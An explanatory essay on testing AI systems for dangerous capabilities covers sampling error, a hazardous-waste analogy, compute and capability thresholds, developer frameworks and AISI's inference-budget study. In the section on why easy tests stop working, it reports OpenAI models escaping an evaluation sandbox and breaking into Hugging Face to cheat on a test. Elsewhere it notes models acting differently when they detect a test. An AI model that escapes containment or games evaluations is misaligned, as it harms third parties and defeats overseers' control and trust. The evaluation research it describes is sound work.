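# Testing whether an AI system is dangerous: sampling, context and staged evaluation

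## What a characteristic-based test is and what it decides

A characteristic-based test classifies something as dangerous when a measured property passes a threshold, rather than when it appears on a list of dangerous things. Developers and government institutes test AI systems this way. They choose a property, such as skill at cyberattacks, give the system tasks that require it, and compare the result with a level they chose beforehand. A system that reaches that level gets extra safeguards or a later release, and otherwise it is released with the ordinary safeguards.

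Suppose a system completes one dangerous task, breaking into a simulated company network, in 30% of its attempts. Each attempt by one system at one task is called a run. The evaluator classes a system as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 20% of runs, but gives this one only a single run, so its score can only be 0% or 100%. There is a 70% chance that the run fails and the evaluator classes the system as harmless. This would be a false negative, because the system's true success rate is above the threshold. The error comes from using a single-sample test, which gives each task one run and treats the outcome as representative, and it occurs even when the test is carried out correctly. Such a test can also err in the other direction. If a system succeeds in 5% of runs, well below the threshold, the test still has a 5% chance of classing it as dangerous.

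AI researchers also use the term "single-shot" evaluation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a paper on how consistently language models refuse harmful requests, reports that single-shot evaluation misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. That is far below the 70% in the example, presumably because most prompts draw the same response nearly every time and most errors occur on borderline prompts. The paper also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature 1.0, responses flipped between refusing and complying at a mean rate of 19.4%. At temperature 0, which should in principle give the same output every time, the rate was still 7.8%.

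"Characteristic-based test" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term in AI evaluation. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar idea, grouping agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning under the label "Property X". It argues that these characteristics are dangerous in themselves, and more so in a highly capable system, and proposes indicators for spotting them. The clearest worked-out model comes from US regulators, who have classed waste by its measured characteristics since 1980.

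### The hazardous-waste model

eCFR's *Definition of hazardous waste*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives two ways a "solid waste" (the term covers liquids too) can count as hazardous. Unless an exclusion applies, a waste is hazardous if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has listed it, or if it exhibits one of four characteristics: ignitability, corrosivity, reactivity or toxicity.

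Before listing a waste for its toxic constituents, the agency weighs many factors. In the Code of Federal Regulations (1996), these include the constituent's concentration and persistence, the quantities of waste that industry generates and the "plausible types of improper management". The agency doesn't have to study each waste this way when it uses a characteristic. It sets the property and the threshold once, and whoever produces a waste must then find out whether it crosses the threshold. Characteristics therefore suit things that appear faster than an agency can study them.

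EPA's reference guide *Hazardous Waste Characteristics* (2009) reprints the two criteria a property must meet to serve as a characteristic. The first is that a waste with the property may cause or significantly contribute to deaths or serious illness, or may pose a substantial hazard when someone improperly treats, stores, transports or disposes of it. The second is that a standardised test available to the waste's producers or to commercial laboratories can measure the property, or that producers can reasonably detect it from their knowledge of the waste. A firm can therefore classify its waste without a laboratory if it knows well enough what went into it.

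The criterion is based on the harm a drum could do if someone handled it improperly, so a producer cannot avoid the label by promising to look after it.

eCFR's *Characteristics of Hazardous Waste* gives the thresholds. With an exception for some watery alcohol solutions, a liquid is ignitable if its flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, lies below 60 °C. A watery waste is corrosive at a pH of 2 or less, or of 12.5 or more. The toxicity test is more roundabout. The laboratory puts the waste through a fixed leaching procedure and measures the liquid extract, and 5.0 milligrams of lead per litre is enough to make the waste toxic. The reason, as EPA explains, is that contaminated liquid may leach from waste on land and pollute ground water. A picture of how the harm would happen therefore sits inside the test.

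Reactivity has no such number. The regulation describes it in phrases such as "reacts violently with water", and in 2009 EPA had no test method for it. Several of the properties that worry AI researchers, like a readiness to deceive, resemble reactivity more than they resemble a flash point.

For all four characteristics, the laboratory must test a representative sample, which EPA's *Sampling* page defines as one that "can be expected to exhibit the average properties" of the whole pile or lagoon. The number of samples needed depends on what the tester wants to show. EPA explains in its August 2002 draft guidance on waste sampling that one representative sample is enough to class a waste as hazardous. No rule directly sets how many are needed to show that a waste is not hazardous. The closest requirement is that a firm petitioning to have its waste taken off the hazardous list must test at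 least four samples.

The guidance calls these two aims proving the positive and proving the negative. To prove the positive, an inspector may take one sample from a spot chosen by professional judgment, because one reading above the limit shows that at least some of the waste exceeds it. In *United States v. Allen Elias* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that the government needed no further samples for that purpose. Proving the negative is harder, because a firm must take enough samples to avoid missing a pocket of high concentration in otherwise clean material.

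Some of this asymmetry carries over to AI. One genuine success shows that a system can do a task, while one failure is only weak evidence that it can't. In the opening example, however, the threshold was a success rate of 20%. Even a success is weak evidence that a system meets that threshold, because a system that succeeds 5% of the time will also produce one occasionally. An evaluator has to say beforehand whether the threshold applies to the average run or the worst one. The waste rules use both standards, since a representative sample stands for the average, while an inspector looks for any portion above the limit.

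### The six links of a test

Any test of this kind, on waste or on software, has the same chain of parts.

| Link | Lead in a waste | The break-in test |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | Toxicity | Skill at cyberattacks |
| Task | The leaching procedure | Breaking into a simulated company network |
| Runs | Representative samples of the waste | Attempts by the system |
| Score | Milligrams of lead per litre of extract | Share of attempts that succeed |
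| Threshold | 5.0 mg per litre | 20% |
| Consequence | A hazardous-waste number, notification and record-keeping | Extra safeguards or a later release |

Going from a characteristic to a task requires a large inference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its guide to AI safety evaluations that most available measures are proxies for the risk. Its example is the worry that an AI model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon. One evaluator might ask whether the model gives technically sound protocols, and score it on a biology benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. Another might ask whether the model helps a bad actor to plan, and time how long people take to draw up a plan with it. The two tests can give different results for the same model.

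Sampling variation is the difference in results that arises only from which tasks and which runs happened to come up. Two quite different systems can both have a success rate of 30%. One succeeds three times in ten at every task, while the other always succeeds at three tasks out of ten and never at the remaining seven. Repeating a single task many times will show that the first system is capable of succeeding, but the second system will get the same result every time, and on seven tasks out of ten it will look harmless.

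Context dependence affects the same two links in a different way. The simulated network may have no defenders watching it, or the evaluator may allow the system too little computing time to finish. Such choices change the score, but nobody can identify them from the score alone. Repeating the test doesn't correct for them, because every repeat takes place under the same conditions. Companies and legislators each decide the threshold and the consequence in their own ways, but a threshold means little unless the test conditions match those that the people who set it had in mind.

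### Three distinctions that change the verdict

Capability is what a system can do when it has adequate means and is trying. Propensity is how often it does something under stated conditions. A system that can write working attack code and refuses 95 of every 100 requests for it has the capability, but its propensity to supply the code under those conditions is 5%. The refusal tests in *The Instability of Safety* measure propensity.

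A low propensity protects less than it seems to because, as that paper points out, an attacker can repeat the request until a harmful response comes. If each try is independent and has a 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty tries will succeed about 64% of the time. When a system fails a capability test, it may lack the capability, or the evaluator may have put too little effort into drawing out its best performance.

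A "system" in these definitions is a model, the trained network that takes in text and puts out text, together with everything around it: the instructions, the filters on what goes in and out, and the harness, which is the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. A model that in a bare chat window can only describe how to scan a network can carry out the scan when a harness gives it a command line. A filter can make the system safer than the model inside it. Whether a model is dangerous therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the configuration, the exact combination under test.

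Under the waste-law definition in eCFR, an unlisted waste becomes hazardous when it first exhibits a characteristic and can lose that status when it no longer does, though some disposal rules may still apply. A verdict on an AI system likewise holds for the configuration tested, and a new tool or model version reopens the question of whether the system is dangerous.

Hazard is the potential to do harm if things go badly. Risk also takes into account how likely and how large the harm is. A drum of solvent with a flash point of 40 °C is hazardous waste even in a well-run warehouse where the risk of fire is small. A model that gives correct laboratory protocols for a dangerous virus is a hazard in the same sense. The risk depends on who can use the model, whether they could find the protocols elsewhere, and whether they have the skill to follow them.

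CSET makes a related distinction between evaluations of a model's outputs and evaluations of what people do with them. Uplift studies are of the second kind. They compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. CSET cites one on planning biological attacks, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which the research organisation RAND published in January 2024. Differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. Models have improved so much since then that the result is poor evidence about present risk, but it still strongly suggests that a score for the model alone leaves out a large factor, the user's expertise.

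### Where the comparison with waste fails

Lead leaches from a waste in the same way no matter who runs the test. The laboratory fixes the conditions, and the sample cannot use tools, follow instructions or tell a test from ordinary disposal. An AI system can use tools and follow instructions, so its score can rise with a better harness or a reworded instruction. It may also recognise signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use, in which case a larger sample only measures its test behaviour more precisely.

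Waste producers can cheat, most simply by dilution, so the rules require firms that claim an exemption for certain metal-recovery residues to certify that they met the limits without impermissible dilution. Developers do something comparable when they tune a system to score well on a known benchmark, which CSET likens to "teaching to the test", but with waste the deception always requires a person.

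The idea of a representative sample is also hard to apply to an AI system. EPA's sampling guidance requires the population under study to be finite, with clear boundaries in space or time, such as the waste water in a 55-gallon drum. Nobody can draw such a boundary around the situations an AI system may encounter once thousands of people use it. The "average properties of the whole" have no settled meaning for such a system until the evaluator decides which tasks and users to include, and in what proportions.

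Evaluators have three main remedies for these weaknesses. More runs on more tasks reduce the error due to chance. For the system in the opening example, the probability that ten independent runs would all fail is less than 3%. Scenario-based evaluation replaces the bare task with a specified path to harm, including an actor, a goal, resources and obstacles, so that the test conditions are closer to those in which the harm would occur. Staged evaluation uses quick, sensitive tests to decide which systems should go on to slower, more realistic ones.

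## Choosing the characteristic and the danger threshold

An evaluator can classify an AI system by how much computation went into training it, by what it can do, or by who will use it and for what. The choice is mostly a tradeoff between certainty and accuracy. Training computation is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. The ability to help a novice make a weapon is much closer to what people worry about, but competent evaluators can disagree about whether a system has it.

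### Compute, capability and context

Laws tend to start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law and AI's review of earlier definitions, explains why compute is attractive. Regulators can verify it, and developers can estimate it before training begins, so they learn early whether a rule will apply, whereas they can measure capabilities only once the model exists.

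The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations in a little over two years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the new model. US export controls on supercomputers had this problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and commercial machines soon passed the limit. The government had to revise the figure repeatedly before the measure itself became obsolete.

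OpenAI has proposed a measure that lies somewhere between compute and capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, the company wants the industry to set shared capability limits using perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten candidates for the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the values OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.

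A capability threshold doesn't become obsolete in the same way, because it stays at the same level of skill however little compute a developer needs to reach it. But it is much harder to apply. *Legal Considerations* points out that nobody can establish "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" as certainly as they can count operations.

Lawmakers have therefore tried combinations, whose effect depends on whether the parts are joined with "or" or "and". A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough operations to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. The second clause would have covered efficient models trained with fewer operations. The final version dropped it and required that the training also cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted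 models above 10²⁶ operations once computing became cheap enough to train them for less.

The EU Act joins its conditions with "or", so a model has to meet only one. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold after weighing criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. The comparative definition keeps up with the technology, but as a test of danger it would pick out the leading models even if all of them were harmless.

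Deployment context, such as the number of users, is rarely enough on its own to determine whether a model is dangerous. The number of users matters a great deal for harms that grow with each user, such as bad medical advice, but much less for a weapon that one small group could build. *Legal Considerations* also discusses classifying models by how well regulators understand them. US chemicals law takes a similar approach, treating any substance missing from the EPA's inventory as new and requiring a licence for it. A model would leave the category of unfamiliar models as regulators learned more about it, but they would still need some proxy for how unfamiliar it was.

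In practice, SB 53 uses compute to decide which developers have duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to that law and the EU's code of practice. The developers choose the capability thresholds themselves. Compute is probably good enough for deciding who has to test, since a false alarm only leads to some unnecessary testing, but it is too crude for deciding what should happen to a particular model.

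### How developers define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three areas on its main list: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability must meet five criteria to be listed, including a plausible path to severe harm and the existence of evaluations that closely track that harm. These two resemble EPA's two criteria for a hazardous characteristic. The drawback of requiring such evaluations is that a danger nobody can measure well drops off the main list. OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities to a research list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

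Each area has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do using the tools available in 2021. The most direct evidence would be an uplift trial in which novices attempt similar but harmless work. A high score on a biology examination wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show how much better novices do with the model than without it.

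A model can meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity in either of two ways. The first is to be able, with tools but without a person's help, to produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in actual use. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. To show this ability, an evaluator would need working exploits against several well-defended systems, confirmation that the flaws were previously unknown, and logs to confirm that no person guided the steps. The second way concerns new strategies for whole attacks. In August 2026, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* only that it could not rule out that its model Astra met the Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, it concluded that Astra did meet it.

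Even these definitions leave much to judgment. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and the High threshold for cybersecurity refers to "reasonably hardened targets", which one evaluator might take to mean a small firm and another a bank. A commentary on the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording may change soon.

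The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel ones. The third combines capability with context. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. The same model could therefore meet the threshold when used inside an AI company but not in a homework app.

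The fourth threshold, on automated research, is unusual because no test of the model could settle whether it has been met. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. The evidence would be a record of progress, which Anthropic would compare with the rate it expected and with the fastest rate over at least three earlier generations of models.

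Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes because the company expects these to change less than the capabilities of any particular model. It rates a model as "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the scenarios Meta has written for those outcomes. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it.

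### From a threshold to a score

To turn one of these definitions into a scored test, an evaluator specifies a threat model, then a bottleneck, then a proxy task and finally a pass mark.

The threat model describes who might cause the harm and how. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, Carter Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as lying behind a gate. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to bring about, not how bad it would be. Each actor has a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials and access. A state already has most of its rungs while a novice has few, and AI can add some of the missing ones.

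An evaluator has to name the actor before choosing the task, because the bottleneck is whatever still keeps that actor from causing the harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges or fissile material, so a test of its explanations would measure a capability that matters little for that person. The same explanations might be very useful to a state that already has an enrichment plant.

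Meta's treatment of cyberattacks shows the remaining steps. In one of its scenarios, AI makes it far cheaper or far faster to compromise an environment with typical security, such as a company's network. The bottleneck is skilled labour, because someone has to find a way in, gain higher privileges and move between machines without setting off alarms. The first proxy task is a set of simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the AI system must exploit a flaw in a single target with few defences to find a hidden piece of text.

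The threshold is 75% on "pass@10", the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If a model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and can stop testing. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and tests it on realistic networks with several machines and standard defences. For example, one complete break-in within ten attempts, without triggering an alert, would confirm the rating.

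Pass@10 is a cautious measure because a system can score high on it while failing most single runs. If all the challenges are equally hard for a system and it succeeds in 13% of single runs, the chance that ten runs all fail is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, so the system just reaches the 75% threshold. Meta does not explain how it derived the 75%, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive it from the threat model, since nobody knows what score on the challenges corresponds to a successful attack on a company. The threshold rests on a judgment that a model scoring below it is very unlikely to be dangerous.

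The security company Irregular describes a more general way of setting the mark in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The evaluator groups tasks by difficulty, runs each several times and works out the success rate at each level. Results for an imaginary system might look like this:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 85% | 40% | 12% | 2% |

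The evaluator then reads off the difficulty at which the curve crosses a cut-off chosen beforehand. With a cut-off of 10%, which Irregular uses as an example, this system has a capability level of 4, and with 50% it has a level of 2. The lower cut-off suits harms that an attacker can attempt repeatedly, and the higher one suits harms where a failed attempt would expose the attacker. A single number is convenient, but it doesn't show the shape of the curve, and it is meaningful only if the test's difficulty levels correspond to difficulty outside the test.

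### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A threat model usually contains more than one path to the harm. Irregular treats each path as a set of minimum requirements, and a system poses the risk if it meets all the requirements in any one set. Suppose an attacker can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and in both cases must then move from machine to machine. A system that is bad at deceiving employees may still get in through the software flaw, but a system that cannot move between machines fails on both paths.

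To rule the danger out, an evaluator has to show that the system fails to meet at least one requirement of every path. Confirming the danger takes only one path, but the evaluator has to show that the system meets all of its requirements, preferably in sequence, because a system that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the whole path.

Tests that take little effort are mostly suited to ruling out danger. Solving simple puzzles, for example, is necessary or nearly necessary for breaking into a defended network, but far from sufficient. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, though a model that passes them hasn't necessarily reached it. Meta likewise describes its first suite of tests as a way to "validate the absence of risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep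 dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, which check what the automated tests appear to show.

Ruling out a danger this way can go wrong in two ways. The list of paths may be incomplete, and Meta concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario. Someone or something other than the system may also supply the missing requirement. In the example, a human attacker could move between machines and leave the rest to the system. The failed test would therefore rule out an attack by the system alone, but not a large boost to a skilled criminal.

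### Why easy tests stop working

A multiple-choice virology test can be a reasonable way to rule out danger as long as some models fail it. Once every new model passes, the test no longer separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. For example, suppose that one new system in ten is truly above the danger threshold, and that 99% of the dangerous systems and 95% of the harmless ones pass an easy test. A pass then raises the probability that a system is dangerous only from 10% to 10.4%. If 80% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the harmless ones pass a harder test, a pass on that test raises the probability from 10% to 64%.

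The harder task also has to be closer to the bottleneck, since an obscure exam question is hard without being informative. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that access to AI models had no significant effect on completing several stages of work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a written plan can be far from a finished product.

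Developers have tended to make their tests harder gradually, moving from recalling facts to troubleshooting a procedure to guiding a beginner in the lab. At each stage, a sceptic can fairly object that the task is still easier than making a weapon. If models improve quickly, they could pass every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a costly delay. Developers could instead decide first what result would justify the delay, then build a test that could produce it. This seems right, at least for dangers that would require the most expensive responses.

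However, such tests cost much more. A biological one may need a laboratory, dozens of participants and several months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. A harder test also misses more of the dangerous systems (20% in the example, against 1% for the easy one), so it can't simply replace the easy test. Realism can also be dangerous. According to CSIS, in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

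### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of skill, while a risk threshold is a level of expected harm, which depends on the users and safeguards as well as the skill. People ultimately care about risk, and a rule based on it could avoid restricting a highly capable model that poses little danger. *Legal Considerations* accepts this advantage in principle but warns that risk is even harder to measure than capability.

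A danger threshold based on the chance of a successful attack is hard to test. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a government will tolerate one successful attack in a thousand years, that five groups a year would try with a model's help, and that none could succeed without it. Each attempt may then have at most a 0.02% chance of success. If safeguards keep nine groups in ten from getting any help, the tolerable chance for each remaining attempt rises to 0.2%. Evaluators could not afford a trial that distinguishes 0.02% from 0.2%, and the number of groups is a guess. They can, however, test whether a system breaks into a test network.

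How much harm counts as unacceptable is also a choice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework, which has to satisfy the law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

Capability thresholds are also harder for a developer to argue away. A company that wants to release a model can always make its estimate of the safeguards a little more optimistic, but it has less freedom to adjust a pass mark it has already published.

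Companies have nevertheless been moving towards arguments about risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first policy tied each capability level to a set of required protections and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. The current policy calls for developers to make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely. One reason Anthropic gives is that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It admits the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

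OpenAI wants similar documents before it continues any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats the "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument used in industries such as aviation, as the ideal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development and deployment.

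The two kinds of threshold work best in sequence. A capability threshold can be used to decide when a developer has to stop and make an argument, and an estimate of risk can be used to judge whether that argument is good enough. Meta roughly follows this sequence, first rating the model without safeguards and then assessing the risk that remains with them. Its illustrative standard for biological weapons is that a model should refuse or answer safely on at least 80% of the prompts in a benchmark, and on at least 40% under a typical range of attacks. These percentages are low if an attacker can keep trying, and Meta says it may raise them for more capable models.

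### The missing causal theory

A flash point predicts fires because chemists understand how vapour ignites. No comparable theory explains how a trained network produces its test score, or when the ability behind the score will carry over to a different task. One objection is therefore that a pass mark is only a correlation and may fail for the next model just when it matters. Perplexity may be an example, since it doesn't capture the improvement that came with step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI doubts that developers can make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

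The best reply is that a test needs less theory the more its task resembles the harm. A driving examiner doesn't know how a learner's brain controls a car, but the test is informative because it consists of driving. Similarly, a system that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can do so, whatever the mechanism. The threat model then explains what an attacker could do once inside, which depends on people and computers that security experts already understand fairly well. Where the task is only an indirect proxy for the harm, evaluators can check it against slower, more realistic tests, as OpenAI does with its deep dives, and repeat the check for each new generation of models.

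This answers the objection for successes on realistic tasks. It is less convincing for failures, because without a theory nobody can rule out that a different prompt or tool would have brought out the ability. It hardly helps with propensity. A driver may behave well for the examiner and speed on the way home, and Meta's threat scenarios include one in which behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in use. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have learned from a cybersecurity score that its models were able to break into another company, but not that they would do it to cheat on a test.

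## Specifying the configuration and the compute budget to be tested

A danger threshold usually refers to "the model", but an evaluator can only test one configuration at a time, and the model's name doesn't specify most of that configuration. Two evaluators can therefore test models with the same name on the same day and honestly report very different scores.

### One name, many systems

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and evaluators may not receive the one that customers get. Anthropic gave two checkpoints of its model Mythos Preview to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, note that the later checkpoint was the first model to complete a cyberattack from start to finish on both of AISI's simulated networks.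 Testing only the earlier checkpoint would have understated what Mythos Preview could do.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, creates more versions. A developer may fine-tune a model to make it better at programming. If the developer has published the network, an outsider may fine-tune it to stop it refusing harmful requests.

The same checkpoint can also run with different tools, harnesses and reasoning settings. The reasoning settings control how much intermediate working the model writes before it answers.

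Two products can be the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are. If Fable refuses to attack a test network, that is poor evidence about what Mythos would do, even though the two have the same underlying skill.

Such choices can change a score substantially. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Pimpale and colleagues on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% when the evaluators made little effort to bring out its best performance, and 62.2% when they made more. The test doesn't measure danger, but a 29-point gap on one that did could easily determine whether a model crossed a threshold.

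### AISI's study of inference budgets

The inference budget is the amount of computation a system may use on one attempt. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and limit it to save time and money. If a run hits the limit, the evaluator records a failure, even though the system might have succeeded with more tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues raised the caps to see how many such successes evaluators were missing. They used seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They tested six of the models on five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, software and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, they took earlier AISI results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks (ten models) and on The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack with 32 milestones (five models). Only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

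The team combined three simple techniques for using more computation. The first was a larger token budget, between 5 million and 30 million per run on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. The second was context compaction. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so when a run on the main benchmarks passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier steps with the model's own summary of them. Third, the team let the model submit up to 999 answers per run on those benchmarks, but ended the run if another model judged that it was repeating itself.

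Each model made five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one, the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer, and in the other it reported whether the answer was correct. The cyber benchmarks had five runs per task, all with feedback on correctness.

The table gives the average gain from increasing the usual published budget to the larger one. Published budgets vary for the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and the gain for each is measured from the largest published budget.

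| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
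| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. Compute still matters for software, although the gains there were small. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same programme of work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the software tasks by about 25%. Most of that gain came before the budget reached the top of the published range. An evaluator who used the bottom of the range, under a million tokens for both software benchmarks, would have missed it.

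On the cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. The team counted a model's score as flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest of the five) at a low score and Mythos Preview (the newest) at a high one.

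HealthBench was the exception, since all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a system can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This fits the results, but the plateau applies only to longer runs. When McFadyen and colleagues scored each HealthBench answer as good or not, letting the model submit repeatedly raised its success rate by 14 points, counting the best answer in the run. The models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who took the last answer would benefit less.

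Feedback also changed the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when it received none. The evaluator should choose between these conditions according to the threat model. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, but a novice following a laboratory protocol may not learn of a mistake for weeks, so a test with immediate feedback would overstate how much the model helps the novice.

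McFadyen and colleagues used one harness and fairly simple methods on the main benchmarks. They regard their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computation can achieve.

### Why a capped budget cuts off the longest tasks first

A budget cap lowers scores more on some tasks than on others. AISI studied 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for each task with the fewest tokens any tested system had used to solve it. Longer tasks generally needed more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest, so the extra tokens seem to go largely to the work itself and not just to wasted steps.

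Suppose, to simplify, that a system needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a person. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it can finish a two-hour task but not a ten-hour one, however skilled it is. The evaluator would see it do well on tasks of up to about two and a half hours and fail abruptly beyond that, and might conclude that it can't plan long attacks.

AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the task The Last Ones. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

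AISI describes the relationship between the time a task takes a human and the tokens it needs as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task sixty times as long needs sixty times the tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. Under this rule, token use rises faster than the exponent implies, so the rule is at best a rough guide to setting a budget. AISI warns that tasks of the same length vary considerably in how many tokens they need.

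The token cap has a large effect on time horizons, a common measure of capability. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the horizon of the most capable models on its cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer might respond quite differently to these two results.

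The horizon became seven times as long with twenty times the budget. If only the budget had been stopping the systems, and the budget a task needs grew in proportion to its length (a power law with an exponent of 1), the horizon would have become twenty times as long. With a smaller exponent, it would have become longer still. A lack of skill or reliability therefore probably stopped some runs too. The larger budget removes one cause of failure, so the remaining failures are better evidence about the system.

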